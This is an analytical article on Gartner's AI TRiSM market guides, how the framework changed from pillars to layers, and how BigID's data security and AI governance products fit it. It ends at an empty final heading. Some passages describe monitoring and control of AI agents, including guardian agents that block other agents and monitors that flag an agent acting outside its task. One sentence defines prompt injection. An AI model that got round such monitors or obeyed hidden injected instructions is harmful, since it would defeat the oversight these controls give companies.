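# BigID and Gartner's AI TRiSM market category

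## What is AI TRiSM, and what does a Gartner market guide do?

AI TRiSM, short for AI trust, risk and security management, is the research firm Gartner's name for a set of controls on how companies use artificial intelligence, and for the market in software that supplies them. The controls range from keeping a list of every AI system in a company to blocking a chatbot's answer because it contains someone's salary.

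Gartner, which calls itself a business and technology insights company (Gartner, 2025), sells research and advice, mostly to the people who choose and run technology in large organisations. Its analysts define software markets, name vendors that sell in them, and write reports for paying clients. Vendors can buy a licence to hand out copies, which Gartner calls reprints, and often ask for readers' contact details in return. Much of what outsiders can learn about AI TRiSM therefore comes from Gartner's free web pages and from vendors quoting the passages that suit them.

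BigID sells software that finds, classifies and controls sensitive data. It has named one of its products AI TRiSM, so the term can mean Gartner's framework, the market Gartner defined around it, or BigID's product.

### Listed, not rated

Gartner's Magic Quadrant places vendors on a chart with two axes, ability to execute and completeness of vision. Gartner's *FAQ* on the format lists seven weighted criteria for execution, including the product itself, pricing and customer experience, and eight for vision, including product strategy and innovation. Each vendor falls into one of four quadrants. Leaders have mature products and a convincing plan. Challengers execute well but may have little to offer new customers later. Visionaries share Gartner's view of where the market is going but have less proof that they can get there. Niche Players do well in one segment or struggle in the wider market.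 A vendor must meet inclusion criteria to appear, but Gartner cautions that an excluded vendor may still be viable.

Gartner publishes Market Guides for markets so young that products and buyers' needs are still changing, and for markets so mature that the products have become nearly interchangeable. A guide defines the market, forecasts its short-term direction and describes some "representative vendors" without rating or ranking them.

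A representative vendor is an example of who sells in the market. In *Market Guide Reprint Tips*, a help page for vendors that distribute reprints, Mavrakis encourages them to use the listing to build credibility and to make clear that it reflects "market presence rather than a qualitative assessment". These goals conflict, because a buyer who sees "named in the Gartner Market Guide" on a vendor's home page will probably read it as praise.

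Gartner requires vendors to print a disclaimer whenever they promote their inclusion in a Market Guide. Under the current wording, a mention in Gartner's research is not an endorsement, and buyers should not read the research as advice to choose only top-rated vendors (Market Guides contain no ratings). Gartner also describes its publications as opinion, not statements of fact, and disclaims all warranties.

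The same rules forbid vendors to quote from the vendor-profile sections of a report. A company can announce that Gartner listed it and quote what Gartner wrote about the market in general, but anyone who wants to know what Gartner wrote about a particular vendor has to read the report.

Gartner says that being a client does not affect whether a vendor is included in a Magic Quadrant or where it is placed. It also says that all vendors under consideration for a given report receive the market definition and inclusion criteria at the same time, whether or not they are clients.

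### From four pillars to four layers

The analyst Avivah Litan is the first author of all three editions of the AI TRiSM guide. The first edition, co-written with Farhan Choudhary and Jeremy D'Hoinne, came out on 1 September 2021. Le, in *Arize AI Listed In 2021 Gartner Market Guide*, announced that Gartner had listed Arize, which sells tools for monitoring machine-learning models, as a "Representative Explainability Vendor", so Gartner was sorting vendors by segment from the start. Gartner also told buyers to expect to combine several specialist tools, because most AI platforms would not provide every function. Vendors' histories of the term are not always reliable. Joynt (2025), in *What is AI TRiSM and Why It's Essential*, written for the data-security vendor Securiti, dates the concept to 2023, two years after the first guide.

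Litan, in *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, an article from October 2022, defined AI TRiSM as a framework that supports the governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and privacy of AI models. "Models" is the important word. The second edition, dated 16 January 2023, kept that focus. Seldon, another monitoring vendor, quotes its four categories of tool, which Securiti's *AI Security & Governance* course calls pillars:

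- Explainability and model monitoring. Explainability tools give reasons for a model's behaviour that a particular audience can follow. Monitoring tools watch for drift (live data moving away from the data the model learned from), unfair results, leaked data and poisoned data.
- Model operations, or ModelOps: the routine work of putting models into production and looking after them there.
- AI application security, which starts with resistance to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that someone has crafted to make a model misbehave.
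- Model privacy, which protects personal data in training and use. Anonos, a "Representative Privacy Vendor" in this edition, sold synthetic data and a form of pseudonymisation.

Gartner (2023) forecast that organisations which put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see their models improve by 50% in adoption, business goals and user acceptance by 2026. It told security chiefs that AI TRiSM could help their companies get models into production faster and reduce the number of models they had. Gartner was describing companies with data science teams that built their own models.

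The third edition, dated 18 February 2025, is written for companies that now also use AI built into software they didn't write. Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)* gives Gartner's new definition: four layers of technical capabilities that support a company's policies for all its uses of AI. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025) lists the layers as AI governance, AI runtime inspection and enforcement, information governance, and infrastructure and stack. The table below matches the old pillars to these layers. The pairing is an inference from vendors' descriptions of the tools and is not Gartner's own mapping.

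| Pillar in the 2023 guide | Where the work sits in the 2025 layers |
|---|---|
| Explainability and model monitoring | AI governance for explanations and periodic testing; runtime inspection and enforcement for live monitoring |
| Model operations | AI governance, as inventory, approvals and life-cycle records |
| AI application security | Runtime inspection and enforcement for hostile inputs; AI governance for attack testing; infrastructure and stack for keys and workloads |
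| Model privacy | Information governance, with some techniques usable in other layers |
| No direct equivalent | Information governance, as control over who and what can open ordinary company files |

The privacy row has some direct support. Security Informed reported that Gartner placed Enveil, an encryption company, in the guide's information governance section, and quoted Gartner as saying that privacy-enhancing technologies fit several layers.

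The bottom row of the table is probably the biggest change. An office assistant can draw on any document its permissions reach, including files that nobody intended as AI data, so folder permissions now also determine which files an AI assistant can use. The scope of the inventory grew too. *What is AI TRiSM?*, an explainer for IBM by Gomstyn and Jonker, reproduces the guide's mandatory features. One is an AI catalogue that has to cover a company's own models, AI embedded in bought applications, AI that staff bring in themselves, and agents. The others are a map of the data that AI systems use, continuous evaluation, and inspection at runtime.

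Seldon's quotations show that the 2023 guide already advised companies to examine third-party applications that contain AI, and live monitoring was already a pillar. The 2025 guide put more weight on stopping a bad transaction while it happens.

### What each layer does

**AI governance** works mainly before an AI system goes live, and then at intervals afterwards. ModelOp's *AI TRiSM Adoption* divides Gartner's version into three functions. The first, visibility and traceability, covers the catalogue, the audit trail, named owners for each system, and documents such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose and limits. Workflow covers approvals, exceptions and questionnaires for outside suppliers. Continuous assurance covers red teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and checks for bias and leakage. Software in this layer can stop a launch but does not normally block individual answers,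 since the governance functions operate offline, according to Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*.

**AI runtime inspection and enforcement** software checks prompts, outputs and the traffic between agents, models and data against policy during each request. It can block a transaction that violates policy, repair it automatically or send it to a person. Joynt lists thirteen kinds of event to monitor, including a user submitting a prompt, an agent fetching documents and a model calling an outside tool. AvePoint's *What You Need to Know from Gartner's 2025 TRiSM Report* (2025) gives redaction, prompt blocking and anomaly detection as typical controls. Because the same input can produce different outputs, a fixed list of forbidden phrases soon becomes outdated. Joynt proposes using AI to do the inspecting, which presumably introduces errors of its own.

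**Information governance** happens mostly before a user sends the AI assistant a request. Scanners search a company's storage, label sensitive material and show who can access it. This category includes data security posture management (DSPM), classification and access-management products. The labels and permissions take effect when the assistant searches for documents to answer a request. Excess access is the usual problem. Joynt cites a 2023 report by the security company Sysdig that found 90% of granted permissions were unused. Another problem is that a file can lose its access rights and labels when a pipeline copies it from its home system into a store that an AI application searches.

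**Infrastructure and stack** is the bottom layer and runs all the time. Mindgard puts endpoint, network and cloud security here, along with management of API keys (the credentials that let one program call another) and confidential computing, which keeps data inside protected hardware while a program processes it.

According to Mindgard's summary, Gartner found no single vendor that dealt with every AI risk. Mindgard describes its own product as covering all four layers.

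### Why two layers counted as new, and why some lists have five

In its 2025 guide, Gartner called AI governance and runtime inspection "new to AI" and described information governance and infrastructure as traditional technology focused on AI. The reasoning goes back at least to the 2023 edition, which Arize AI quotes as saying that AI brings challenges "that conventional controls do not address". Gartner repeated the line almost word for word in 2025. An ordinary access control checks who is asking and which file they want, but it cannot judge whether a paragraph a model has just written breaks a rule. Written policy has a similar limit. Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* states that a policy sets expectations but cannot enforce behaviour while a system is running.

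That argument is strong for runtime inspection but weaker for AI governance, because inventories, approvals and model documentation look a lot like the model operations pillar with a wider scope. ModelOp, for instance, supports the case for AI governance by citing gains in model operations at Fidelity Investments. According to a Gartner presentation at a March 2025 conference, Fidelity doubled the speed of its model production and cut the time spent managing live models by 67%.

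Gartner also observed that AI governance and runtime inspection were partly merging into one market segment. Daxa, in announcing its 2025 listing, named the two together as a single use case. ModelOp objects to the merger. It sells governance software and has an interest in keeping the category separate, but it also has a good practical reason. When a company rents AI as an online service, the supplier runs the software, and the customer often cannot insert its own runtime controls. The customer can still keep an inventory, demand documents and refuse approval.

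*Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*, a December 2024 article by Litan, lists five technology functions. The fifth is traditional technology protection, which Gartner describes as protection that is not specific to AI. The Market Guide, published two months later, defined the market with four layers. The most likely explanation is that the article covers everything a company needs, while the guide covers a market, and including general security products such as firewalls would make that market too broad to be of much use to buyers.

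Vendors mix the two counts. PointGuard AI's *Demystifying AI TRiSM* lists five layers, then advertises a product that spans "all four Gartner-defined layers". The post also acknowledges that the product lacks DSPM and data classification, which are central to information governance.

### An overshared pay file

Suppose someone in human resources saves a salary spreadsheet in a shared folder and leaves it open to the whole company. Months later, a sales employee asks the company's AI assistant what the engineering team earns. The assistant searches only the files that this employee can already open, but those include the spreadsheet, so it passes the relevant rows to a language model and returns a summary.

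Infrastructure controls would catch an outsider with a stolen key, but they detect no problem here because the employee signed in properly, the connection is secure and the assistant's credentials are valid.

Information governance has the best chance of preventing this, because it can act before anyone asks the assistant a question. A scan could recognise salary data, label the file as confidential and flag that thousands of people can open it. If someone then restricts access, the assistant won't find the file. However, Joynt warns that tools which only sample a data set can miss sensitive material in unexpected places. Without a label, the file passes the permission check because the folder is open to everyone. A copy of the spreadsheet in another system may also have lost its restrictions. Even when a scan reports excess access, the file stays open until somebody acts on the report.

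If the file slips through, runtime inspection could still detect a confidential label on the retrieved rows, or pay figures in the draft answer, and mask or block them. It would be less effective against a summary such as "senior engineers earn about a fifth more than sales managers", which contains no name and no number that looks like a salary. It also has to account for who is asking, because a payroll manager may be entitled to the same summary, and a filter that blocks both people will soon draw complaints. If the assistant's supplier allows no outside inspection, the company depends on whatever filter the supplier built.

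AI governance could have prevented the episode at the approval stage. A data map would have shown that the assistant could reach the shared folders, and a test before launch could have included a few questions about pay. A reviewer might then have delayed the launch until someone had fixed the permissions. Afterwards, the audit trail would help establish who saw what. But governance software that works offline would not stop the assistant from answering, and an approval from January would not prevent someone from opening a folder to everyone in March.

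### The 80% forecast

The pay-file case involved no attack. Gartner forecast in its 2025 guide that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would result from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. By internal violations, it meant oversharing of information, unacceptable use and misguided AI behaviour.

Public sources give little basis for the number. Monitaur repeats the forecast without giving a method. Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* page follows the forecast with a statement that 318 senior executives involved in data security took part in a survey, but does not connect the two. The survey may instead relate to the next sentence on the page, a different forecast about information governance teams. AvePoint's *Gartner® Research* page offers the closest thing to a reason, a finding from the guide that malicious hacks against enterprise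 AI were still uncommon while data compromises from internal oversharing were prevalent. That finding supports the direction of the forecast but not the 80% figure.

The wording also makes the forecast easier to meet than it first appears. "Misguided AI behavior" counts as internal, so a model's own errors are grouped with employee misuse, and nearly everything short of a deliberate attack counts toward the 80%.

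Scoring it would require counting unauthorised AI transactions across many companies and recording the cause of each. Few companies could contribute. In a McKinsey study Joynt cites, only 27% of organisations deploying AI monitored all of its outputs. Between March and May 2025, Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders, of whom 29% reported an attack on their generative AI infrastructure in the previous twelve months and 32% reported an attack on AI applications through the prompt. Those figures are slightly at odds with "still uncommon", but they don't supply the missing count because they measure the share of organisations attacked, not the number of incidents. A company that suffered one attack may have had a thousand careless disclosures in the same year.

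Infosecurity Magazine reported that 69% of cybersecurity leaders surveyed by Gartner had evidence, or suspected, that employees were using public generative AI at work. Only some of that use will have broken company policy. The forecast period ends on 31 December 2026, and none of these figures shows whether the 80% forecast was too high or too low.

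## Was BigID listed, and which layers does its software cover?

There is no public confirmation that Gartner named BigID in any edition of the AI TRiSM Market Guide or placed it in a particular layer. Several vendors announced that they were in the February 2025 edition, and some named their layer. BigID seems to have made no such announcement, but it may still be in the guide's vendor table, which does not seem to be openly available.

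### The evidence for and against a listing

Other vendors' announcements show what confirmation of a listing would look like. Concentric AI, which sells DSPM software, calls itself a representative vendor for information governance. AIShield, a Bosch-owned AI security business, gives its category as AI governance and runtime inspection and enforcement, which combines the two upper layers. Enveil (2025) announced that Gartner had specifically mentioned its use of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Lasso Security (2025) published its announcement on 20 April, two months after the guide.

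BigID usually publicises its recognition by Gartner. It advertised its appearance in 16 of Gartner's 2023 Hype Cycle reports, which chart how mature technologies are, and promoted its place as a Challenger in a 2026 Magic Quadrant. Yet it mentions no listing on its AI TRiSM product pages, where one would help sales most. This is only weak evidence that BigID wasn't listed, because vendors pay for the right to distribute a reprint, and a company may decide that an unranked mention isn't worth the money.

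The paragraph of honours at the end of BigID's press releases is weaker evidence. In August 2025, BigID (2025) named the World Economic Forum, Forbes and Forrester there, among others, but not the AI TRiSM guide, and the August 2026 version also omits the guide. Neither version includes the Hype Cycle reports, so BigID clearly doesn't put every Gartner mention in that paragraph. A Gartner client could check whether BigID is listed by opening the guide.

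### Why information governance is the likely layer

If Gartner did list BigID, it most likely did so in the information governance layer, judging by the DSPM software BigID sells. Concentric AI says readers of its copy of the guide will find "featured DSPM vendors" in that layer, so Gartner evidently treated DSPM as an information governance product. Gomstyn and Jonker also put DSPM among the traditional technologies that support AI TRiSM, which fits Gartner's description of the two lower layers.

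BigID closely matches the description of a DSPM vendor. BigID's *DSPM Is All Grown Up* compares the company's software with the features that BigID says Gartner makes mandatory for DSPM: finding data, classifying it, scoring its risk, analysing who can access it, and reporting for compliance and audit. There is weaker evidence in Gartner Peer Insights' *BigID Next*, the customer-review page for BigID's main product, which lists Gartner's DSPM guide as recommended reading.

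There is also a case for the upper layers, because AppSOC attributed its own inclusion to governance and runtime controls, including posture management and AI discovery, and BigID now sells products of both kinds. But BigID launched most of its AI controls after February 2025, so Gartner's analysts would have known it mainly for its data security software when they wrote the guide.

### What BigID sells as AI TRiSM

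BigID probably launched its AI TRiSM product between 16 June and 2 October 2025, some months after Gartner's guide. The trade site MarTech Series republished the launch press release without a date, but the release uses the phrase "AI governance". On 16 June BigID (2025) still called one of its fields "AI data management". By 2 October BigID (2025) had switched to "AI governance".

The product has three parts, which BigID calls AI data trust validation, AI risk assessments and AI security posture management. All three run inside BigID's existing data security platform.

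AI data trust deals with what goes into a model. The software first scans an AI system's data and labels personal, health and financial information. According to BigID's *AI TRiSM*, the scan also covers vector databases, which store text so that AI applications can search it by meaning. The software then traces where the data came from and where it went. BigID (2025) launched its tracing product, AI Data Lineage, on 29 April. BigID's *Manage AI Risk* describes a trail from raw sources through training data to prompts and outputs. The software then checks the data's sensitivity, accuracy and consent metadata, which records what people agreed to. A company might learn this way that a training set contains customer records it had collected for billing.

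BigID doesn't explain how it tests accuracy, which is the hardest of these checks. A scanner can recognise a salary figure but usually can't verify it from the file alone.

AI risk assessment starts from an inventory of AI systems and scores each one. BigID lists the inputs as data sensitivity, access, usage, policy violations, exposure and compliance impact, but gives no weights, so an outsider can't work out why one chatbot would score worse than another. The software puts the results into assessments that follow outside frameworks, mainly the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It also keeps the documents an auditor would ask for.

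The assessments also cover suppliers. BigID's Vendor AI Assessment, the subject of the June release, examines how a supplier uses AI, what data it can reach and how it trains its models. Help Net Security's *BigID Vendor AI Assessment reduces third-party AI risk* adds that the product has workflows for scoring, documenting and fixing each risk. The outlet's *BigID unveils AI Privacy Risk Posture Management* describes a separate product with automated assessments for privacy teams.

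AI security posture management monitors AI systems already in use. It scores models by their behaviour, exposure and access patterns, and looks for unauthorised use and unusual access to sensitive data. A related function, Shadow AI Discovery, finds unapproved models. According to TMCnet's *BigID's New Push on Shadow AI Discovery*, the software then flags sensitive data in the model's training or use and maps which teams or individuals are using the model and in what environment. Security staff can apply a policy, restrict access or start remediation from the same screen.

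BigID is less consistent about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. On the product page it promises to detect attempts, but in the launch release it promises to mitigate the attacks. Detection can mean an alert after the attack, whereas mitigation needs a control that acts before the model follows the hidden instruction. BigID describes no such control in either place.

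### Controls on prompts and agents

BigID has since added access control for prompts and answers during conversations with AI systems, which it announced in October 2025. According to Security MEA's *BigID Unveils Access Control for AI Conversations to Stop Data Leaks*, the software detects personal, financial or regulated data in either direction, redacts or masks it, and limits what users see according to their access rights. It also keeps a timeline of the conversation for investigators. BigID's chief executive, Dimitri Sirota, gave the example of payroll data that ends up in a model, where employees without the right privileges then ask for it. This is very close to the pay-file case, and Sirota's solution was to stop the data when the model responds.

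In March 2026 BigID announced a form of data loss prevention that stops employees from submitting sensitive data to AI tools. It relies on BigID's classification of the data instead of keywords or filenames. That should help catch a confidential file with a harmless name, if BigID has classified the file correctly.

The same month, BigID (2026) extended its access controls to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. ChannelDrive's *BigID Extends Data Access Governance to AI Agents* describes three functions. The software finds the agents in a company and records which data stores they use and what permissions they hold. It compares those permissions with what each agent has done and suggests which to remove. It also tracks agents' reads, writes and data transfers as they happen.

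BigID (2026) announced two further controls on 4 August. Agentic Access Control decides what an agent may access based on the sensitivity of the data and the agent's current task, and updates that decision when the task changes. Intent-Based Activity Monitoring compares what the agent does with what it is supposed to be doing. For example, if an agent assigned to summarise support tickets opens a payroll file that its permissions allow, an ordinary permission check would find nothing wrong, but the monitor should flag the mismatch.

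How well this works depends on how BigID establishes the intent. The company cites the agent's declared purpose and metadata from its inventory of AI applications but gives no details. A purpose as loose as "help the finance team" would leave the monitor little to compare against. BigID also says the monitor flags such actions, which is weaker than blocking them.

### Where these functions fall in the four layers

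The table below sorts BigID's functions into Gartner's 2025 layers. The sorting is inferred from BigID's own descriptions, and Gartner's analysts might sort them differently.

| Gartner layer | Functions BigID describes | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | AI inventory, risk and supplier assessments, audit evidence | No red teaming or bias testing among the functions on its main product pages |
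| Runtime inspection and enforcement | Masking and redaction in prompts and answers, data loss prevention, agent monitoring | Which AI applications BigID can intercept, and whether the agent monitor can block anything |
| Information governance | Data discovery, classification, lineage, access analysis, removal of excess permissions | How it tests data for accuracy |
| Infrastructure and stack | Very little | No endpoint or network security, and no confidential computing |

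Information governance is by far BigID's strongest layer. The software can report a problem with a file and also quarantine, mask or delete the file, or restrict access to it. In the pay-file case, it could close the shared folder as well as report it.

Agentic Access Control belongs in two rows. Its rules about which data an agent may reach are information governance, but the software applies them while the agent is working, so it is also partly a runtime control. BigID markets it as a "missing governance layer" for agents, which is not one of Gartner's four layers.

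BigID's deployment options could make its coverage of the infrastructure layer look broader than it is. Customers can run the platform on their own systems, with their own language models and no outside connection. This protects their copy of BigID but doesn't secure the servers and networks on which their other AI systems run.

The table relies almost entirely on BigID's own claims. These are more useful when they specify what the software reads and what it then does, such as comparing an agent's permissions with its activity, because a buyer can ask to see that in a trial. A buyer can't test phrases such as "end-to-end coverage" or the frequent claims to be first in the industry. BigID's descriptions of the AI controls also give no error rates, so a buyer can't tell how often the prompt filter misses a salary or masks a harmless number. Customer reviews help a little. Gartner Peer Insights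 had 82 reviews of BigID Next, including a five-star review from November 2025 that said it met the company's data protection goals. That review supports the information governance row more than the newer AI controls.

### BigID's changing definition of AI TRiSM

BigID has explained AI TRiSM in at least three ways, and none of them follows Gartner's four layers. Its explainers, *AI TRiSM* and *The AI TRiSM Framework*, use the four pillars of the 2023 guide and credit them to Gartner. At the product launch, BigID divided AI TRiSM into data trust, risk assessment and security posture. Its current product page, *Build AI You Can Trust. Secure the Data Behind It*, follows the acronym, with one heading each for trust, risk, security and management.

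The two versions partly organize the same material differently, but the meaning of "trust" has also changed. In *AI TRiSM*, BigID defines AI trust as transparency, fairness and explainability in AI decisions. On the current product page, trust comes from knowing the data's lineage, ownership, usage and compliance status. The focus has moved from whether people can understand and accept a model's decisions to whether a company keeps its records in order.

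The second definition fits what BigID sells. None of the product's three parts explains a model's decision, so a bank that has to tell a customer why a model refused a loan would need another tool. Proof that the training data was clean and properly collected doesn't give the reason for the refusal. BigID also only partly matches the old model operations pillar. It can inventory models and assess their risk, but deploying them and maintaining them in production requires other software.

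Gartner's 2025 guide also put more emphasis on data, but it kept evaluation of the AI systems themselves as a separate requirement. BigID's account has the least detail on that requirement.

### When a product has the category's name

A buyer could wrongly conclude from the name that BigID's AI TRiSM product covers everything in AI TRiSM. A company with "AI TRiSM" on its list of requirements could buy the product, tick off the item and still have no red teaming, no explanations of model decisions and almost nothing in the infrastructure layer. A name such as "BigID AI Data Security" would make this mistake less likely.

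It would also be wrong to conclude that Gartner has approved the product. In its explainers, BigID credits Gartner with the framework and then describes what its own software can do. BigID's *KI-Risiken in Wettbewerbsvorteile verwandeln mit AI TRiSM*, a mostly English post on its German site, describes a framework "introduced by Gartner and expanded upon" in a white paper by BigID and Databricks, a data platform company. BigID names only Databricks as its co-author, but a hurried reader might think the white paper was a joint effort with Gartner. *Before You Trust AI, Trust Your Data* (2025), an invitation on a Cloud Security Alliance forum to a session with Databricks, Accenture and BigID, promises to bring "the AI TRiSM framework" to life without mentioning Gartner.

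BigID makes no false claim of a listing in this material. It uses a term that Gartner coined and that many vendors now use. Gartner's disclaimer rule applies when a vendor promotes its inclusion in a report, which BigID's AI TRiSM pages don't do. BigID's AI TRiSM product page therefore lacks the notice on Concentric AI's download page that Gartner does not endorse any vendor.

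## How has Gartner divided the market since, and where does BigID appear?

Gartner has turned parts of AI TRiSM into separate markets with their own reports. BigID is confirmed to appear in only one of the reports below, the January 2026 Magic Quadrant for data and analytics governance, where it is a Challenger. It is not among the 13 vendors in Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, published in June 2026.

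| Gartner report | Date | AI TRiSM layers it draws on | BigID's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Guide for DSPM | 2025 | Information governance | No public confirmation of a listing |
| Market Guide for AI Governance Platforms | 4 November 2025 | Mainly AI governance, with some runtime enforcement and data mapping | No public confirmation of a listing |
| Magic Quadrant for Data and Analytics Governance Platforms | 6 January 2026 | A separate market that overlaps with information governance | Challenger |
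| Market Guide for Guardian Agents | 24 February 2026 | AI governance and runtime inspection and enforcement | Absent from a public summary of the vendor table |
| Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms | 16 June 2026 | As in the November guide | Not among the 13 rated vendors |

Gartner's own definition ties guardian agents to two of the layers. The other entries in that column are inferences from what the products do.

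Gartner does not seem to have published a newer AI TRiSM guide than the edition of 18 February 2025, which IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* cites. Bigeye's *AI TRiSM explained* (2026), a June article from a company that sells data-monitoring software, mentions no later edition and treats the guardian agents guide as an extension of the framework. Gartner left 25 months between the second and third editions, so a fourth may still come.

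### What an AI governance platform has to do

Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* gives Gartner's definition: tools that ensure organisations follow their own policies, regulations and industry standards on responsible AI. The platforms must cover the same wide range of AI as the AI TRiSM catalogue. Gartner requires eight features:

- an inventory of AI use cases, applications, agents and models, with owners and deployment status
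- workflows for approving new AI uses, with formal sign-off
- a catalogue of AI risks and regulations, with ways to assess and reduce each risk
- documents that prove what a company tested, assessed and fixed
- an audit trail
- a map of the data that each AI system uses
- connections to other software, such as data governance platforms and AI security tools
- automated enforcement of AI policies at runtime.

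Most of this comes from the AI governance layer, except the last item. In AI TRiSM, Gartner described the governance functions as working offline, whereas an AI governance platform also has to enforce policy while the AI is running. The data map is partly information governance, although Gartner allows a platform to get it by connecting to a separate data governance product. A company could therefore buy an AI governance platform from one vendor and use BigID for the data map.

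Some vendors divide the market differently. Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* puts runtime traffic inspection under AI security, which the company considers a separate discipline with different owners. It wants governance software to collect signals from security tools, not replace them. This division suits Credo AI because it sells governance software, but Gartner still rated the company in the AI governance Magic Quadrant.

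### The spending forecast

Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts that spending on these platforms will grow from $492 million in 2026 to more than $1 billion by 2030, or about 19% a year. Gartner bases this on its expectation that fragmented AI regulation will quadruple by 2030 and cover 75% of the world's economies, driving $1 billion in total compliance spending. It doesn't explain how it gets from the spread of regulation to the platform forecast, or how the two billion-dollar figures relate.

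Gartner also argues that older compliance software can't handle risks such as bias and real-time automated decisions. In its survey of 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025, those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to report highly effective AI governance. The platforms may have helped, but companies that already took governance seriously were probably also more likely to buy one.

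Trustible (2026), an AI governance vendor, attributed a quite different forecast to Gartner, with the market growing from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion by 2030, or 67.5% a year. At that rate, the market would be worth about $180 million in 2026, well under half of Gartner's February figure. The two forecasts may cover different products. When Trustible (2026) reissued its press release five weeks later, it left the forecast out.

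Gartner also predicts that 75% of AI platforms will include governance features by 2027, according to Credo AI. If that happens, some companies may decide they don't need a separate product, which would make the spending forecast harder to reach.

### The 13 vendors in the first Magic Quadrant

OneTrust, one of the rated vendors, published a text description of the chart that gives these positions:

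| Quadrant | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Leaders | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur, OneTrust |
| Niche Players | Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot, SAP |

The public abstract of Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) lists the same 13 vendors. This companion report scores their products on 13 capabilities and four uses: risk and compliance, security, governance operations, and agent governance. Gartner's page, like the vendors' descriptions, shows that BigID is not among the rated vendors.

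The reason for BigID's absence is not public. Gartner's inclusion criteria for this Magic Quadrant are in the full report, and the vendors' announcements don't reproduce them. Gartner also gives honourable mentions to some vendors it doesn't rate. Trustible announced that it received one, but there is no public list to show whether BigID did too.

Most companies that sell AI governance software are also missing from the chart, so a company can sell in this market without appearing there. Holistic AI quotes Gartner as counting over 100 vendors that market AI governance capabilities, few of which have products that meet all the needs of a large company.

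### Guardian agents

A guardian agent is an AI system that supervises other AI. Gartner (2025) applies the term to assistants that help people review content and to autonomous systems that can redirect or block another agent's actions. For example, a guardian agent could stop an AI purchasing agent from paying an unapproved supplier.

Gartner published its first market guide for guardian agents on 24 February 2026. Litan is again the first author, according to Silverfort, which distributes the report. Holistic AI quotes the guide's definition, "a blend of AI governance and AI runtime controls in the AI TRiSM framework". The required features are also close to the framework's terms. *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, an unsigned summary on a security wiki, lists them as visibility and traceability, continuous assurance and evaluation, and runtime inspection and enforcement.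 A product must offer all three, so one that only monitors agents doesn't qualify.

Gartner's main argument for a separate market is that the large AI platforms build safeguards for their own agents, but those safeguards don't work outside each provider's cloud. A company whose agents work across several clouds would need an independent product to supervise them all. That argument is reasonable, but the product would need access to all of those clouds, so the company would have to secure it too. Gartner recommends controls on these guardian products, including restricted permissions and permanent logs.

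Gartner's expectations for the market seem to have fallen. In June 2025, Gartner forecast that guardian agents would account for at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. In the February 2026 guide, the figure was at least 6%, or more than $3 billion a year.

BigID does not appear in the wiki's version of the vendor table, which sorts companies into six segments. The wiki presents the names as examples, so Gartner's own table may still list BigID. Gartner listed Varonis, which competes with BigID in DSPM, among the specialists in agent security and risk, so a background in data security did not disqualify a vendor. BigID announced its main controls for AI agents in March and August 2026, after the guide came out.

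### Why BigID is a Challenger in data governance

Data and analytics governance software helps a company set rules for its data, such as who owns it, what business terms mean and how accurate it must be, and check that people follow them. Its main users are business staff, whereas BigID has traditionally sold to security and privacy teams. *Magic Quadrant for Data and Analytics Governance Platforms* (Raj and De Simoni, 2026) rated 15 vendors, including BigID for the first time.

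To qualify, a vendor needed at least 50 paying customers using the product in production, ten large deployments, and a place among the top 25 on Gartner's Customer Interest Indicator. The indicator combines measures such as client enquiries, web searches and social media followers, so it reflects attention as well as product quality. Gartner dropped Global Data Excellence because it scored low on the indicator, although Gartner still described its product as strong.

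BigID and Microsoft are the only Challengers, and both are new to the chart. Raj and De Simoni describe one of them, clearly BigID, as using its security products to enter the wider data governance market. They write that BigID has around 350 customers, mostly in North America, and is known for data loss prevention, privacy management, and AI risk and security management.

Gartner lists three strengths. BigID can find and classify data in many systems, especially documents and other unstructured data, and prepare that content for AI applications to search. It has a framework for managing AI risks from detection to compliance, with human oversight. It also has screens designed for different users, including data stewards, AI teams and lawyers.

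The first caution matters more to a buyer. Raj and De Simoni found that BigID's main product strategy is to add to customers' existing governance tools, such as those from Collibra, Alation and Microsoft. They advise buyers to check whether BigID can serve as their main data governance platform. They also warn that its prices tend to be higher than competitors', and that its lighter version for smaller companies lacks some advanced features.

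In its announcement, BigID described the placement as a sign of demand for a more integrated approach to governing data and AI. It quoted Gartner's general remark that separate governance tools lead to overlap and higher costs, but didn't mention the cautions.

### BigID and the DSPM guide

Whether Gartner's 2025 DSPM guide lists BigID is less certain. In its post on the guide, BigID claims to have every required feature but never says that Gartner listed it, so the post is not evidence of a listing. By contrast, Symmetry Systems (2025) announced its inclusion on 8 October, and Forcepoint's *Gartner®: Market Guide for Data Security Posture Management* calls Forcepoint a representative vendor.

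There is better evidence that Gartner considers BigID a DSPM vendor. Gartner Peer Insights lists BigID Next in its DSPM category, with 56 ratings. Gartner may still have left BigID out of the guide, since a Market Guide names only example vendors.

The DSPM category already includes some AI functions. According to Forcepoint, the guide lists five main uses for DSPM: securing AI, data loss prevention, privacy and data governance, control of access rights, and cloud security. BigID says the optional features that Gartner considers common include enforcing policies on generative AI and protecting data in AI pipelines. A vendor can therefore sell a fair amount of AI security and still be a DSPM vendor in Gartner's terms.

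### Is BigID an AI governance platform?

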